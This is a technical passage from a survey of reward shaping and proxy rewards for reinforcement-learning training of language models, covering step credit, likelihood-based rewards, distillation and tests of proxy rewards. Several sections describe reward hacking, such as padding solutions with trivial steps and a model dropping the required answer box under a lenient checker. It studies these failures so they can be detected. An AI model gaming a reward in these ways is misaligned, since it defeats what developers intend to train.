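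*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) restates this result, including the requirement that finished outputs have zero potential, and notes that the result still holds if the potential function changes during training. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) gives the converse, that only step rewards of this form are guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular task, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

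The dense reward in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) doesn't meet the requirement about finished outputs. The paper uses a reward model's score for each prefix as the potential. In its derivation the prompt scores zero, so the sum of the dense rewards telescopes to the score of the finished response. That score differs between responses, so GRPO receives it as a second reward on top of the outcome reward. If the second reward can exceed 1, a wrong response can outrank a right one. A smaller second reward can't cause that, but it still favours some right responses over others.

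### Two ways to credit a step

The most informative potential is the probability that the current policy will reach a correct answer from a prefix, which is the prefix's *value*. A finished output has value 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. The last difference then includes the outcome, so a separate final reward is unnecessary.

Take a wrong solution with three steps, whose prefix values run 0.4, 0.7, 0.2, 0.

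| Step | Value before | Value after | Own difference | Sum of this and later differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Crediting each step with its own difference rewards the good first step and puts most of the penalty on the second. Crediting each step with the sum of its own and later differences penalises all three. But the two rules give the same credit on average. After the first step, 70 per cent of continuations succeed, which gives that step a summed credit of $1-0.4=+0.6$, and the other 30 per cent fail, which gives it −0.4. The average is +0.3, the same as the step's own difference.

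The summed credit is the outcome minus the value of the prefix before the step. That value is the same for every step the model might write next, so it acts as a baseline and doesn't change the expected gradient. The same is true of any other function of the prefix. If the developer estimated the prompt's value as 0.9 when it was really 0.4, the credit for every possible first step would fall by 0.5, but the expected gradient would still be correct.

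A step's own difference contains no outcome (except at the last step), so $\Phi(h_t)$ has to stand in for it. The correct expected gradient is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V(h_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\text{step }t\mid h_{t-1})\Big],$$

where $V(h_t)$ is the current policy's true probability of success from $h_t$. Replacing $V$ with a different function changes the gradient, unless the error is the same for every step the model might write after a given prefix.

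This stricter condition is worth accepting because the credit is less noisy. Suppose that after the first step the model writes a sound second step (value 0.9) five times in seven and the flawed one (value 0.2) twice in seven. The average squared credit for the second step is 0.30 if the credit is the outcome minus the prompt's value, 0.21 if it is the sum of differences, and 0.10 if it is the step's own difference.

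### What breaks each rule

Normalising step scores across a group before summing them, as *DeepSeekMath* did, can break the summed rule. Suppose a group contains four wrong solutions, with 2, 2, 4 and 8 steps, to a prompt with value 0.4. Each solution's differences sum to −0.4, so the average over all 16 steps is −0.1. Subtracting this average adds 0.1 to every step. The first step then gets a summed credit of +0.4 in the eight-step solution, 0 in the four-step solution and −0.2 in each two-step solution, so the update favours the longest wrong solution. Outcome-only GRPO would make no update from this group. If the potential function regularly overestimates the value of prompts, the average difference is usually negative, and longer solutions gain credit in most groups.

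With own-difference credit, subtracting a fixed number from every step is harmless, because each step's credit then has its own baseline.

*TACO* (2026) applies the shaping formula to language models that call tools. The method checks whether the model could answer correctly before and after a call, and credits the call with the change. The paper cites the 1999 theorem to argue that this is sound, but does not claim an end-to-end guarantee, because GRPO normalises the credit across the group and the check only approximates a prefix's value.

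Using another policy's values breaks the own-difference rule. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, succeeding 60 per cent of the time with a laborious one and 20 per cent with an elegant one. A stronger model would succeed 70 and 90 per cent of the time respectively. Under the stronger model's values, the laborious method gets a credit of −0.1 and the elegant one +0.1, while under the current model's own values they get +0.2 and −0.2. The first update using the stronger model's values therefore lowers the current model's success rate, though it might still help later if the model learns to finish the elegant method. The same error can arise when a developer calculates values for an early checkpoint and keeps using them after the policy has changed.

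Setlur and colleagues measure progress under a separate *prover* policy. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* lists this approach among the sources of step credit. A prover is useful when the current model fails from nearly every prefix, because the model's own values are then all close to zero and can't rank the steps. A prover that succeeds from every prefix can't rank them either. By the covariance identity, tilting the current policy slightly towards steps the prover values highly raises the policy's success rate if the two sets of values covary positively across the possible next steps. The prover therefore has to distinguish between steps and rank them in broadly the same order as the current policy's values do.

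Learned values cause a different problem. Suppose a value network rates the prefix after the flawed second step at 0.95 instead of 0.2. The own-difference credits become +0.3, +0.25 and −0.95, so the flawed step gets more credit than the sound alternative, which gets +0.2. The third step's negative credit doesn't correct this, because it applies equally to every possible third step and cancels out as a baseline. The summed rule would still give the flawed step −0.7.

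Developers can avoid both problems by estimating values with the current policy. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* cut each solution at five fixed positions, sampled a few continuations from each cut and credited each segment with the change in their success rate. Such estimates are correct on average, so the expected gradient is too. When the true value is 0.7, an estimate from four continuations has a standard deviation of 0.23, but sampling noise accounted for only 4 per cent of the average squared size of the update. Sampling the continuations takes a lot of compute, however, and outcome-only GRPO was more accurate when given the same amount.

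### Adding up step scores

Many process reward models estimate whether each step is correct, not how much it changes the chance of success. Adding up these scores rewards longer solutions. Eight steps that score 0.6 each total 4.8, while three steps that score 0.9 each total 2.7. If the scores were independent probabilities of correctness, the longer solution would have a 1.7 per cent chance of containing no mistake and the shorter one a 73 per cent chance. At β = 1, the exponential tilt would still increase the longer solution's probability about eightfold relative to the shorter one's.

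The scores don't telescope, so each additional step adds to the total. Shifting the scores doesn't solve this. If the developer subtracts 1 from every score, the totals become −3.2 and −0.3, and an output with no steps scores higher than both, with a total of 0.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models for other reinforcement-learning tasks, also discusses how bonuses given at every step can favour longer attempts and delay the end of a task. Giving a bonus once, at a milestone, prevents it from accumulating but may still change which attempts the reward favours.

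Averaging the scores gives 0.6 and 0.9, which ranks these two solutions correctly. But a model can raise its average by adding trivial steps. A solution with scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 averages 0.63, and ten added restatements that each score 1.0 bring the average up to 0.92. PURE, a method from 2025, instead bases credit on the minimum score, which stays at 0.1 however many restatements the model adds. The minimum has its own bias, because an extra step can lower it but never raise it. A model can therefore raise its reward by leaving out a necessary step that the reward model tends to score low.

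### The likelihood of a reference answer

Training data often include a reference answer but no reliable program for checking other answers against it. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriFree, which needs no such program. The model writes its reasoning $z$, the training code appends the reference answer $a^*$, and the reward is the probability the model assigns to that answer, $\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$.

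If exactly one string counts as right, this reward has the same expected value as a checker's verdict:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbf 1\{a=a^*\}\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\big].$$

If a line of reasoning leads to the right answer 30 per cent of the time, a checker returns a reward of 1 in 30 per cent of samples and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree always returns 0.3. This is the value of the prefix that ends just before the answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's gradient estimate is never noisier than the checker's.

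The reward itself depends on the model's weights, so its gradient has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\big)\Big].$$

The first term makes helpful reasoning more likely. The second makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning, with more weight where the answer was already probable.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions with answers shorter than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2 per cent, compared with 65.9 for one trained with a verifier model. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 46.9, compared with 47.0 with a verifier. The two methods performed roughly equally, but the conditions were favourable because short answers seldom have many correct forms.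 The verifier runs also included penalties for format and length, so the verifier was not the only difference between the two rewards.

Now suppose "1/2" and "0.5" are both right but only "1/2" is in the data. The model uses each of two lines of reasoning half the time.

| Reasoning | Probability of "1/2" | Probability of "0.5" | Probability of a wrong answer | Proxy reward | Chance of being right |
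|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Decimals | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The first term of the gradient makes the model reason in fractions more often, where it makes more mistakes. The second term partly compensates by making "1/2" more likely after reasoning in fractions, which also reduces wrong answers. If each line of reasoning and each answer has its own logit, the cosine between the full proxy gradient and the gradient of accuracy is about −0.1, so the first small steps lower accuracy.

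Even so, this proxy is safer than a judge that overrates bad answers. If the reference answer is correct, its probability can't exceed the total probability of all correct answers, so a model that gives the reference answer 90 per cent of the time is right at least 90 per cent of the time. If training drives the proxy to its maximum, accuracy therefore reaches its maximum too. But accuracy can fall along the way, and training may stop before it recovers.

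Summing the probabilities of all correct strings would make the proxy exact again. Zhou and colleagues tried adding equivalent answers in mathematics, but results improved only slightly. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts several equivalent answers and uses the most likely one, which would give the correct ranking in the example. For free-form text, no list can cover every correct wording. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that VeriFree replaces the false positives of verifier models with the false negatives of exact matching.

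*RLPR* (2025) deals with varied wording by averaging the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead of multiplying them, so one unexpected synonym lowers the reward only slightly. According to figures in *Checking the Checkers*, this reward scores a right answer above a wrong one about 90 per cent of the time on general questions, compared with 69 per cent for a verifier model and 61 per cent for a rule-based one. But the average isn't the probability of any answer, so it can exceed the chance of being right. Suppose the reference is "increases by 5 per cent" and the reasoning leads to "decreases". The first token might have probability 0.01 and the other four 0.98 each, because they follow naturally once the training code has supplied "increases". The product is 0.009, but the average is 0.79.

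### Taking the logarithm

For long answers, multiplying token probabilities gives a number too small to learn from. If each token in a 100-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. The logarithm of that probability is −10.5, and it rises to −5.1 if each token's probability rises to 0.95. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses this logarithm as a reward to give graded feedback instead of a pass-or-fail verdict.

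The logarithm also changes the objective. Suppose one style of reasoning always gives the right answer a probability of 0.4, and another gives it 0.9 half the time and 0.01 the other half. The second style is right more often, 45.5 per cent of the time rather than 40. But its average log-probability is −2.36, compared with −0.92 for the first, so the less accurate style gets the higher log reward.

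*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compares these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. The table gives results for the Qwen2.5 model on MATH, a set of competition problems. For greedy accuracy, the model outputs its most likely token at each step. For sampled accuracy, it draws tokens from its distribution. Perplexity falls as the model assigns the reference answer a higher probability, so lower is better.

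| Reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.25 |
| Probability of the reference answer | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.85 |
| Log-probability of the reference answer | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.55 |

The log reward hardly changed the model's most likely answer but lowered its score by 11 points when answers were sampled. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that the log reward penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the model spreads probability over several plausible answers. This drop matters little if the model always gives its most likely answer.

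This may also explain an earlier disagreement. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier methods based on the logarithm did worse than a verifier. They suggest this is because the log reward gives full weight to raising the probability of the reference answer, even after bad reasoning. For example, if the reference answer is 6 apples, a model whose reasoning arrives at 7 would still be trained to answer 6. Kwiatkowski and colleagues instead attribute at least one of those poor results to evaluating with sampled answers. Their results with greedy decoding support this but don't rule out harm to the reasoning itself.

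On long mathematical proofs, rewarding plain probability did not improve the Qwen model, and perplexity stayed at 3.27. The log reward reduced it to 2.77, the same as ordinary supervised training on the reference proofs. But the model's reasoning before it answered also shrank from about 226 tokens to 5, so training with the log reward had become a form of supervised training that took more compute. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with lower log-probability in the original model, which would push training towards shorter reasoning at first. Penalties that preserved the reasoning made performance worse.

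*Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* calculates the log-likelihood of the answer after every step. This takes much less computation than sampling continuations, but it measures how well the model could answer if it stopped there. After the first line of a long calculation, a model might be very unlikely to give the answer immediately but very likely to reach it by continuing. These likelihoods are therefore not prefix values. They would be safe as potentials under the summed rule if the potential of finished outputs were set to zero, but they would generally give the wrong expected gradient under the own-difference rule.

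### Distillation from a teacher

On-policy distillation also provides a dense reward, because a teacher model scores every token the student writes. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines how this reward interacts with an outcome reward. In this paper, the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model with the correct solution in its prompt. The student sees only the problem, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at each token.

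For a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, the cosine between the teacher's gradient and the outcome reward's gradient averaged +0.14 on 157 wrong answers and −0.11 on 51 right ones.

The outcome gradient raises the probability of the student's text when the answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong. The teacher's update tended to lower that probability in both cases, judging by its cosines of −0.14 and −0.11 with the direction that would raise it. It therefore tended to agree with the outcome reward on wrong answers and oppose it on right ones.

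Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine is higher on wrong answers if the teacher leans away from the student's text on average across the two groups. They assume this lean rather than derive it. It may arise because the teacher has seen a particular solution and gives its wording higher probability. The student's tendency to sample tokens to which it gives high probability can't explain the lean alone, because at any single position the teacher's push on the sampled token averages exactly zero over all the tokens the student might have drawn. The lean must therefore involve effects between positions, how the cosine scales each answer, or how answers were selected for the sample.

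If the two averages stayed fixed, the overall average would turn negative once the student answered more than $0.14/(0.14+0.11)=56$ per cent of problems correctly. A teacher could then help a student while it is weak and hinder it once it improves. But the average cosine can differ from the cosine of the combined gradient, because answers with larger gradients count for more in the combined gradient.

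*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found better agreement on wrong answers. The average cosine was only about +0.03 on a set of yes-or-no questions, with a standard deviation between 0.83 and 0.91 across tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the difference in average cosine between right and wrong answers was not statistically significant, though a weighted version of the difference was. The evidence is therefore better for the direction of the effect than for its size.

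Jiang and colleagues then trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters for 500 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They counted a run as collapsed when its reward stayed below 0.05 for ten consecutive steps. The run with equal weights on the teacher and the outcome reward averaged a reward of 0.86 over the first 100 steps, against 0.84 for GRPO alone, but collapsed at step 221. GRPO alone also collapsed, at step 412, so the teacher can't be the only cause. On the harder MATH problems, GRPO alone collapsed and the combination did not, while the reverse happened on SVAMP, another set of school problems.

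Opposing gradients are also unlikely to have directly caused the collapse at step 221. In the combined GSM8K run, the outcome gradient was on average about 3,400 times as large as the teacher's. With equal weights, a cosine of −0.11 would slow the first-order gain in outcome reward by only $0.11/3400$, or about 0.003 per cent. Jiang and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism in which repeated conflicts at individual tokens make the student's answers less varied, until whole groups receive the same reward and GRPO has no reward differences to learn from.

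The test of single updates is inconclusive. At tokens where the two gradients conflicted, the teacher's update alone raised the log-probability of the student's token by 0.00003, and GRPO alone by 0.00073, but the combined update lowered it by 0.00024. First-order effects add linearly, so an equal mixture should have raised it by about 0.00038, the average of the two. Something other than the local conflict must have contributed to the fall.

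One of their remedies drops the teacher's signal at tokens where its gradient opposes the outcome gradient. It kept an average reward of 0.81 over the last 100 steps on GSM8K. But it also rescales both signals and caps the teacher's weight at 0.15 instead of 0.5, so the result doesn't show which change prevented the collapse.

*When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) filters whole answers instead. It adds up the teacher's rewards over each answer and keeps a right answer for distillation only if the total is not negative, and a wrong answer only if the total is not positive. Within the answers it keeps, the rewards on individual tokens can still conflict with whether the answer is right. The filter is also likely to discard a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. In standard on-policy distillation, the token rewards are log-ratios whose average over the student's own text is never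 positive, so negative totals are common even for good answers.

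## Testing a proxy reward before training

For most proxies, no one has proved that the expected gradient matches that of the true objective, so developers have to test a new reward model, judge or step reward. The tests range from scoring a fixed set of labelled answers, which takes the least compute, to training dozens of small models, which takes the most.

### Ranking accuracy

The usual test of a reward model needs a set $S$ of labelled examples. Each example consists of a prompt $x$, an output $y^+$ that annotators preferred, and one or more outputs $y^-_1,\dots,y^-_K$ that they liked less. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of examples in which the proxy gives the preferred output the highest score:

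$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_k r_P(x,y^-_k)<r_P(x,y^+)\Big\}.$$

A proxy that scores responses at random picks the preferred response 50 per cent of the time when there is one alternative and 25 per cent when there are three. The test is popular because it needs only preference labels, not true rewards, and public benchmarks such as RewardBench2 supply the labels.

The formula for accuracy doesn't include the policy, so a reward model has the same accuracy whichever language model it trains. In the earlier example with an ordinary answer, a good answer and an exploit, the proxy ranks only one of the three pairs correctly, an accuracy of 33 per cent. When the exploit starts at a probability of one in a thousand, tilting towards this proxy still raises true reward at first. If the ordinary answer, the good answer and the exploit instead start at probabilities of 0.7,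 0.1 and 0.2, the accuracy is still 33 per cent, but the covariance of the two rewards is $0.07-0.28-0.04=-0.25$ and true reward falls from the first step.

Ranking accuracy also ignores the size of score differences. A reward model that gives preferred outputs 0.51 and all others 0.50 is as accurate as one that gives them 1 and 0, but its plain policy gradient is a hundred times smaller. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation would remove this particular difference.)

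### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues propose a version of the test that takes some account of the policy. Policy gradient generally lowers the probability of outputs that score below the policy's average, so misranking two such outputs often does little harm. *Harm-aware accuracy* therefore forgives a misranking if every dispreferred output scores below $\bar V_P(x)$, the average proxy reward of outputs that the language model itself writes for the prompt:

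$$\mathrm{HAcc}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_k r_P(x,y^-_k)<\max\{r_P(x,y^+),\,\bar V_P(x)\}\Big\}.$$

Suppose the proxy gives the model's outputs an average score of 0.5, the preferred output 0.2 and the alternative 0.3. Ranking accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct, because training would probably make both outputs rarer. That is reasonable if both outputs are poor, but not if the preferred one is excellent, since training would probably discourage a good answer. Harm-aware accuracy can never be lower than ranking accuracy, and a proxy that scores every labelled output below the model's average gets 100 per cent. The usefulness of the score therefore depends on how the labelled outputs compare with the model's own.

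The test adds little work. A developer has to sample outputs from the language model and score them, and can reuse the same samples for every candidate reward model.

To see which test predicts training better, Shang and colleagues took four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families and trained each one three times on each of 13 reward models. They trained with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. For each language model, they calculated the rank correlation between the 13 reward models' accuracy and the gain in true reward that each produced. They also calculated the *regret*, the percentage of the best available gain that a developer would lose by picking the most accurate reward model.

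Harm-aware accuracy usually had the higher correlation and the lower regret. The pattern was similar with another set of prompts, another stand-in for the true reward, and a GPT model as judge. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to differ significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level, so none of these correlations would be convincing alone. Similar results across several language models and datasets are better evidence, although the comparisons share many reward models.

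The conditions also favoured both tests. ArmoRM supplied both the preference labels and the final measure of success, so the labels agreed perfectly with the true reward, and the labelled examples came from the prompts used in training. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench2 instead, it predicted training results much less well. They suspect that rankings carry too little information about the true reward for any test of this kind to work very well, and that benchmarks omit many of the prompts and outputs that matter.

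They also tried giving more weight to examples whose outputs the language model was likely to write, but this didn't consistently help. They conclude that improbable outputs are not the main reason why ranking accuracy predicts poorly. This conclusion is weaker than it looks because their weights use the average probability per token. Take two 100-token outputs with average token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The first is about 130,000 times as likely as the second, but its weight is only 1.125 times as large. The experiment therefore hardly tested an accuracy measure that concentrates on outputs the model would write.

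### The cosine on a batch of outputs

A more direct test compares the two gradients on a batch of the model's own outputs. This requires a true reward for each output in the batch. It also requires the gradient $s_i$ of each output's log-probability, which takes one backward pass per output. If $A_P$ and $A_T$ are the lists of advantages under the proxy and true rewards, the two updates are weighted sums of the same vectors $s_i$, and their cosine is

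$$\cos(g_P,g_T)=\frac{A_P^{\top}K A_T}{\sqrt{A_P^{\top}KA_P}\,\sqrt{A_T^{\top}KA_T}},\qquad K_{ij}=\langle s_i,s_j\rangle.$$

The matrix $K$ is the kernel from the general formula for gradient alignment, restricted to the sampled outputs. Once a developer has $K$, they need only another proxy's scores to test that proxy on the same batch.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for a model that trains on its own labels. The model answers a question several times, and the training code treats the most common answer as correct. Suppose four outputs give the answers 12, 12, 15 and 18, and 15 is right. The proxy rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the true rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0, so GRPO's advantages are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.73, −0.58). If the four output gradients are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the proxy and true gradients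 is −0.58. If the fourth output's gradient is three times as long as the others, the cosine is +0.26. The sign changes without any change in the rewards because both rewards are 0 for the fourth output, and a longer gradient gives that agreement more weight.

Computing $K$ for every prompt during training would be expensive, so the paper uses a simpler quantity, the distance $d=\|A_P-A_T\|$ between the two lists of advantages. For $G$ outputs, the cosine is at most

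$$1-\frac{2}{4\kappa G/d^2-(\kappa-1)},$$

where $\kappa$ measures how unevenly $K$ stretches different lists of advantages. When $\kappa=1$, the cosine equals $1-d^2/2G$ exactly. In the example, $d^2$ is 12.6, which gives −0.58 again. With the longer fourth gradient, $\kappa$ is 7 and the bound rises to 0.30, just above the actual 0.26. The bound only works in one direction. A large distance rules out good alignment, but a small one doesn't guarantee it.

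Wang and colleagues used this distance to choose which prompts to give true labels when they could label only 20 per cent of them. They trained Qwen3 models and averaged accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True labels where $d$ is largest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| True labels for all prompts | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

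In the first two rows, the remaining prompts used the model's own labels. Correcting the prompts with the largest $d$ improved the two larger models by 3 and 4 points but didn't improve the smallest. This is moderate evidence that a large difference in advantages indicates a harmful label. Calculating $d$ requires the true label, which makes the method impractical, so Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict $d$. This version scored higher, at 25.7, 37.1 and 43.6, but it also discarded many prompts whose labels looked unreliable, which explains at least part of the improvement.

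### A separate reference for step rewards

When the true reward is a checker's verdict on the final answer, its gradient is easy to estimate with outcome-only GRPO. A step reward is supposed to improve on that estimate, so comparing it with the outcome update would be of little use to the developer. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* instead builds a reference gradient from sampled continuations. The reward under test is the segment credit described earlier, estimated from continuations sampled at five cuts in each solution. The reference uses a separate set of continuations. If both used the same ones, a lucky continuation could raise a segment's credit in both, and their gradients would agree on that segment only because they shared the sample.

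The test then removes the part of each gradient that could be produced by reweighting whole outputs. Outcome-only GRPO gives every token in an output the same credit, so its update is a weighted sum of whole-output gradients. A developer could get a different weighted sum by changing the weights, without any step scores. Step scores can therefore add something new only through the part of the update that remains.

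For example, suppose an output has two steps with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any whole-output update is a multiple of (1, 1) because it gives both steps the same weight. Credits of 3 and 1 for the two steps give the update (3, 1), which equals (2, 2) plus (1, −1). Weighting the whole output by 2 produces (2, 2), but only step credit can produce (1, −1), because it is perpendicular to (1, 1). The test measures the cosine between the perpendicular part of the proxy update and that of the reference gradient.

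The mean cosine was 0.84 over four tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Two control rewards show that this agreement wasn't automatic. One shuffled the step credits within each output, and the other used the log ratio between the current and reference policies' probabilities. Their updates had perpendicular parts of similar relative size, but their cosines with the reference were −0.01 ± 0.06 and −0.01 ± 0.08.

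Training results were much less encouraging. The researchers added the step reward to the outcome advantage with different weights and trained for 32 updates, the same number as outcome-only GRPO. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, final accuracy was within 3 points of outcome-only GRPO over 14 pairs of runs. With a weight of 5, it was 12.4 points lower. In a sweep of 43 runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, no setting beat the average gain from outcome-only GRPO.

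The runs with a weight of 5 show most clearly that a proxy reward can pass a gradient test while accuracy falls. The cosine stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 at every checkpoint, but accuracy fell from 25 to 12 per cent. The policy's entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, compared with 0.18 to 0.20 at low weights, and its KL divergence from the initial policy was about 30 times as large. According to the paper, this pattern is consistent with over-optimising the step reward.

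A cosine measures the direction of a policy update but not its length, and even a well-aligned update lowers the true objective if it is too long. If the objective curves downwards equally in every direction, an update with a cosine of 0.97 lowers it once the update exceeds about twice the ideal length.

Step length may not be the whole explanation. The runs used Adam and clipped large gradients, which limits how much a higher weight can lengthen a step. A higher weight also makes the outcome reward a smaller part of the update. In addition, the cosine could miss some damage because it covers only the part of the update that whole-output weights can't produce. The rise in entropy isn't a sufficient explanation either. The researchers measured accuracy by always taking the model's most likely token, so more random sampling could not have lowered it unless the most likely tokens had also changed.

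### When the reference shares the proxy's flaws

Estimating the two gradients from separate samples removes the noise they would share, but it doesn't remove errors common to both. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, the step reward and the reference gradient both depend on sampled continuations, a limit on their length and a checker. If the checker accepts wrong answers, both gradients push the model towards those answers, and the cosine similarity between them remains high.

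The same study found a real example. Its default checker read the answer from a box, the standard format for these mathematics problems, but accepted the last number in the output if there was no box. A correct answer therefore earned the same reward with or without the box, and some models gradually stopped using it. The researchers counted an evaluation as drifted when accuracy under the default checker was more than 10 points above accuracy under a strict checker that required the box. In one set of runs, up to 49 of 408 evaluations had drifted. The most extreme run they describe ended with 81.4 per cent accuracy under the default checker and 0.4 per cent under the strict one.

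This drift may do little harm if the developer wants only the right number, but it makes the model almost useless if another program has to read the box. A gradient test that used the default checker for both the proxy and the true objective would have missed the problem, because that checker scores boxed and unboxed answers equally. Some early runs also gave correct answers more credit for being shorter than the others in their group. Leaving out the box saves a few tokens, and the paper attributes part of the drift to this bonus. When the researchers retrained the affected configurations with the strict checker, none of 2,196 evaluations showed drift, and accuracy didn't fall.

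A developer can catch this kind of flaw by building the reference with a stricter checker or with expert labels on a small sample. The reference only needs to be better than the proxy where the proxy is wrong, but finding those cases may take more work than calculating the gradients.

### Gradient efficiency

A cosine also ignores noise and cost. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* includes both in a second test, *gradient efficiency*. If $u$ is the update from one random batch and $\hat g_T$ is the reference gradient, the efficiency is

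$$\frac{\big(\mathbb E\langle u,\hat g_T\rangle\big)^2}{\mathbb E\|u\|^2}.$$

The formula comes from a lower bound on the gain from one step. If the curvature of the objective is at most $L$, a step of size $\eta$ gains on average at least $\eta\,\mathbb E\langle u,g_T\rangle-\tfrac L2\eta^2\,\mathbb E\|u\|^2$. With the best $\eta$, this bound equals the efficiency divided by $2L$. Noise increases $\mathbb E\|u\|^2$ and so lowers the efficiency. Without noise, the efficiency is the squared cosine times $\|g_T\|^2$.

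Because the inner product is squared, a reward whose gradient points in exactly the wrong direction gets the same efficiency as a perfect one, so a developer has to check the sign of the inner product separately. The sign was positive for every reward in the study.

The researchers measured efficiency per update on 96 batches from the untrained model, relative to outcome-only GRPO. Dividing this by the relative number of tokens per update gives efficiency per generated token. With four continuations per cut, continuations made up 91 per cent of all tokens, so each update used about 11 times as many tokens as an outcome-only update. An efficiency of 1.63 per update is therefore $1.63/11\approx0.15$ per token.

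The study predicts accuracy from efficiency by assuming that training for $t$ tokens with a reward of efficiency $e$ per token gives the same accuracy as training for $e\,t$ tokens with outcome-only GRPO. The next table compares these predictions with training runs of 12.25 million tokens. Outcome-only GRPO reached 41.2 per cent accuracy in a run of that length.

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens spent on them | Efficiency per update | Efficiency per token | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
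|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.55 | 0.45 | 35.9% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 83% | 1.60 | 0.27 | 31.9% | 29.9% |
| 4 | 91% | 1.63 | 0.15 | 27.5% | 26.3% |

The test correctly ranked the three rewards and predicted that all would do worse than outcome-only GRPO. The ranking is not very impressive, since the three are almost equally efficient per update and counting tokens would have given the same order. The test's main contribution was predicting the size of each deficit to within 2 points.

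An error of 2 points could reverse the prediction for a reward that might win by 1, but not for one that will lose by 7 or 15. The study also tried two rewards based on a *critic*, a small regression that predicts success from the model's internal activations and so needs no continuations. Their efficiencies per token were 1.36 and 1.15, which implied average leads of 2.0 and 0.9 points during training. The actual leads over 24 pairs of runs were 0.2 and 0.0. On average over training, the test overestimated all five rewards by 0.8 to 1.8 points.

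The formula's assumptions partly explain the error. It assumes one step of plain gradient ascent from the initial policy, with the best step size for each reward, whereas training took many Adam steps at a fixed learning rate and the policy changed throughout. So far the test looks useful for rejecting poor proxy rewards, but not for approving a reward with a small predicted gain.

The efficiency formula also shows that a badly aligned proxy can be the better choice for a single step. Ignoring noise, a proxy that uses no extra tokens and has a cosine of 0.5 achieves 25 per cent of the maximum efficiency per token, while a perfectly aligned reward that uses 11 times as many tokens achieves 9 per cent. Over a long run, though, the badly aligned proxy may lead to the wrong policy, and efficiency at the start can't predict whether it will.

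### Short training runs at equal cost

The test that takes the most compute is to train with the proxy on a small scale and measure the result. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* reports 1,668 such runs on six Qwen and Llama models, testing step rewards and rules for choosing training prompts. The researchers wrote down their main predictions before each set of runs and compared methods using the same random seeds. The result for the step reward with four continuations per cut on the 1.5-billion-parameter model depended on what the comparison held equal.

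| Held equal | Step reward minus outcome-only GRPO, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Updates (50 each) | +1.5 |
| Generated tokens (12.25 million each) | −14.3 |
| Training time (0.14 GPU-hours each) | −7.8 |

With 12.25 million tokens, training made 584 updates using outcome-only GRPO and 50 using the step reward. The gap is smaller at equal training time because each continuation takes little time. Software can generate the continuations in large batches, and the model never trains on them.

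The step reward lost because each update took too much compute, not because of misalignment. Its expected gradient is close to correct by construction, and each of its updates was better than an outcome-only update.

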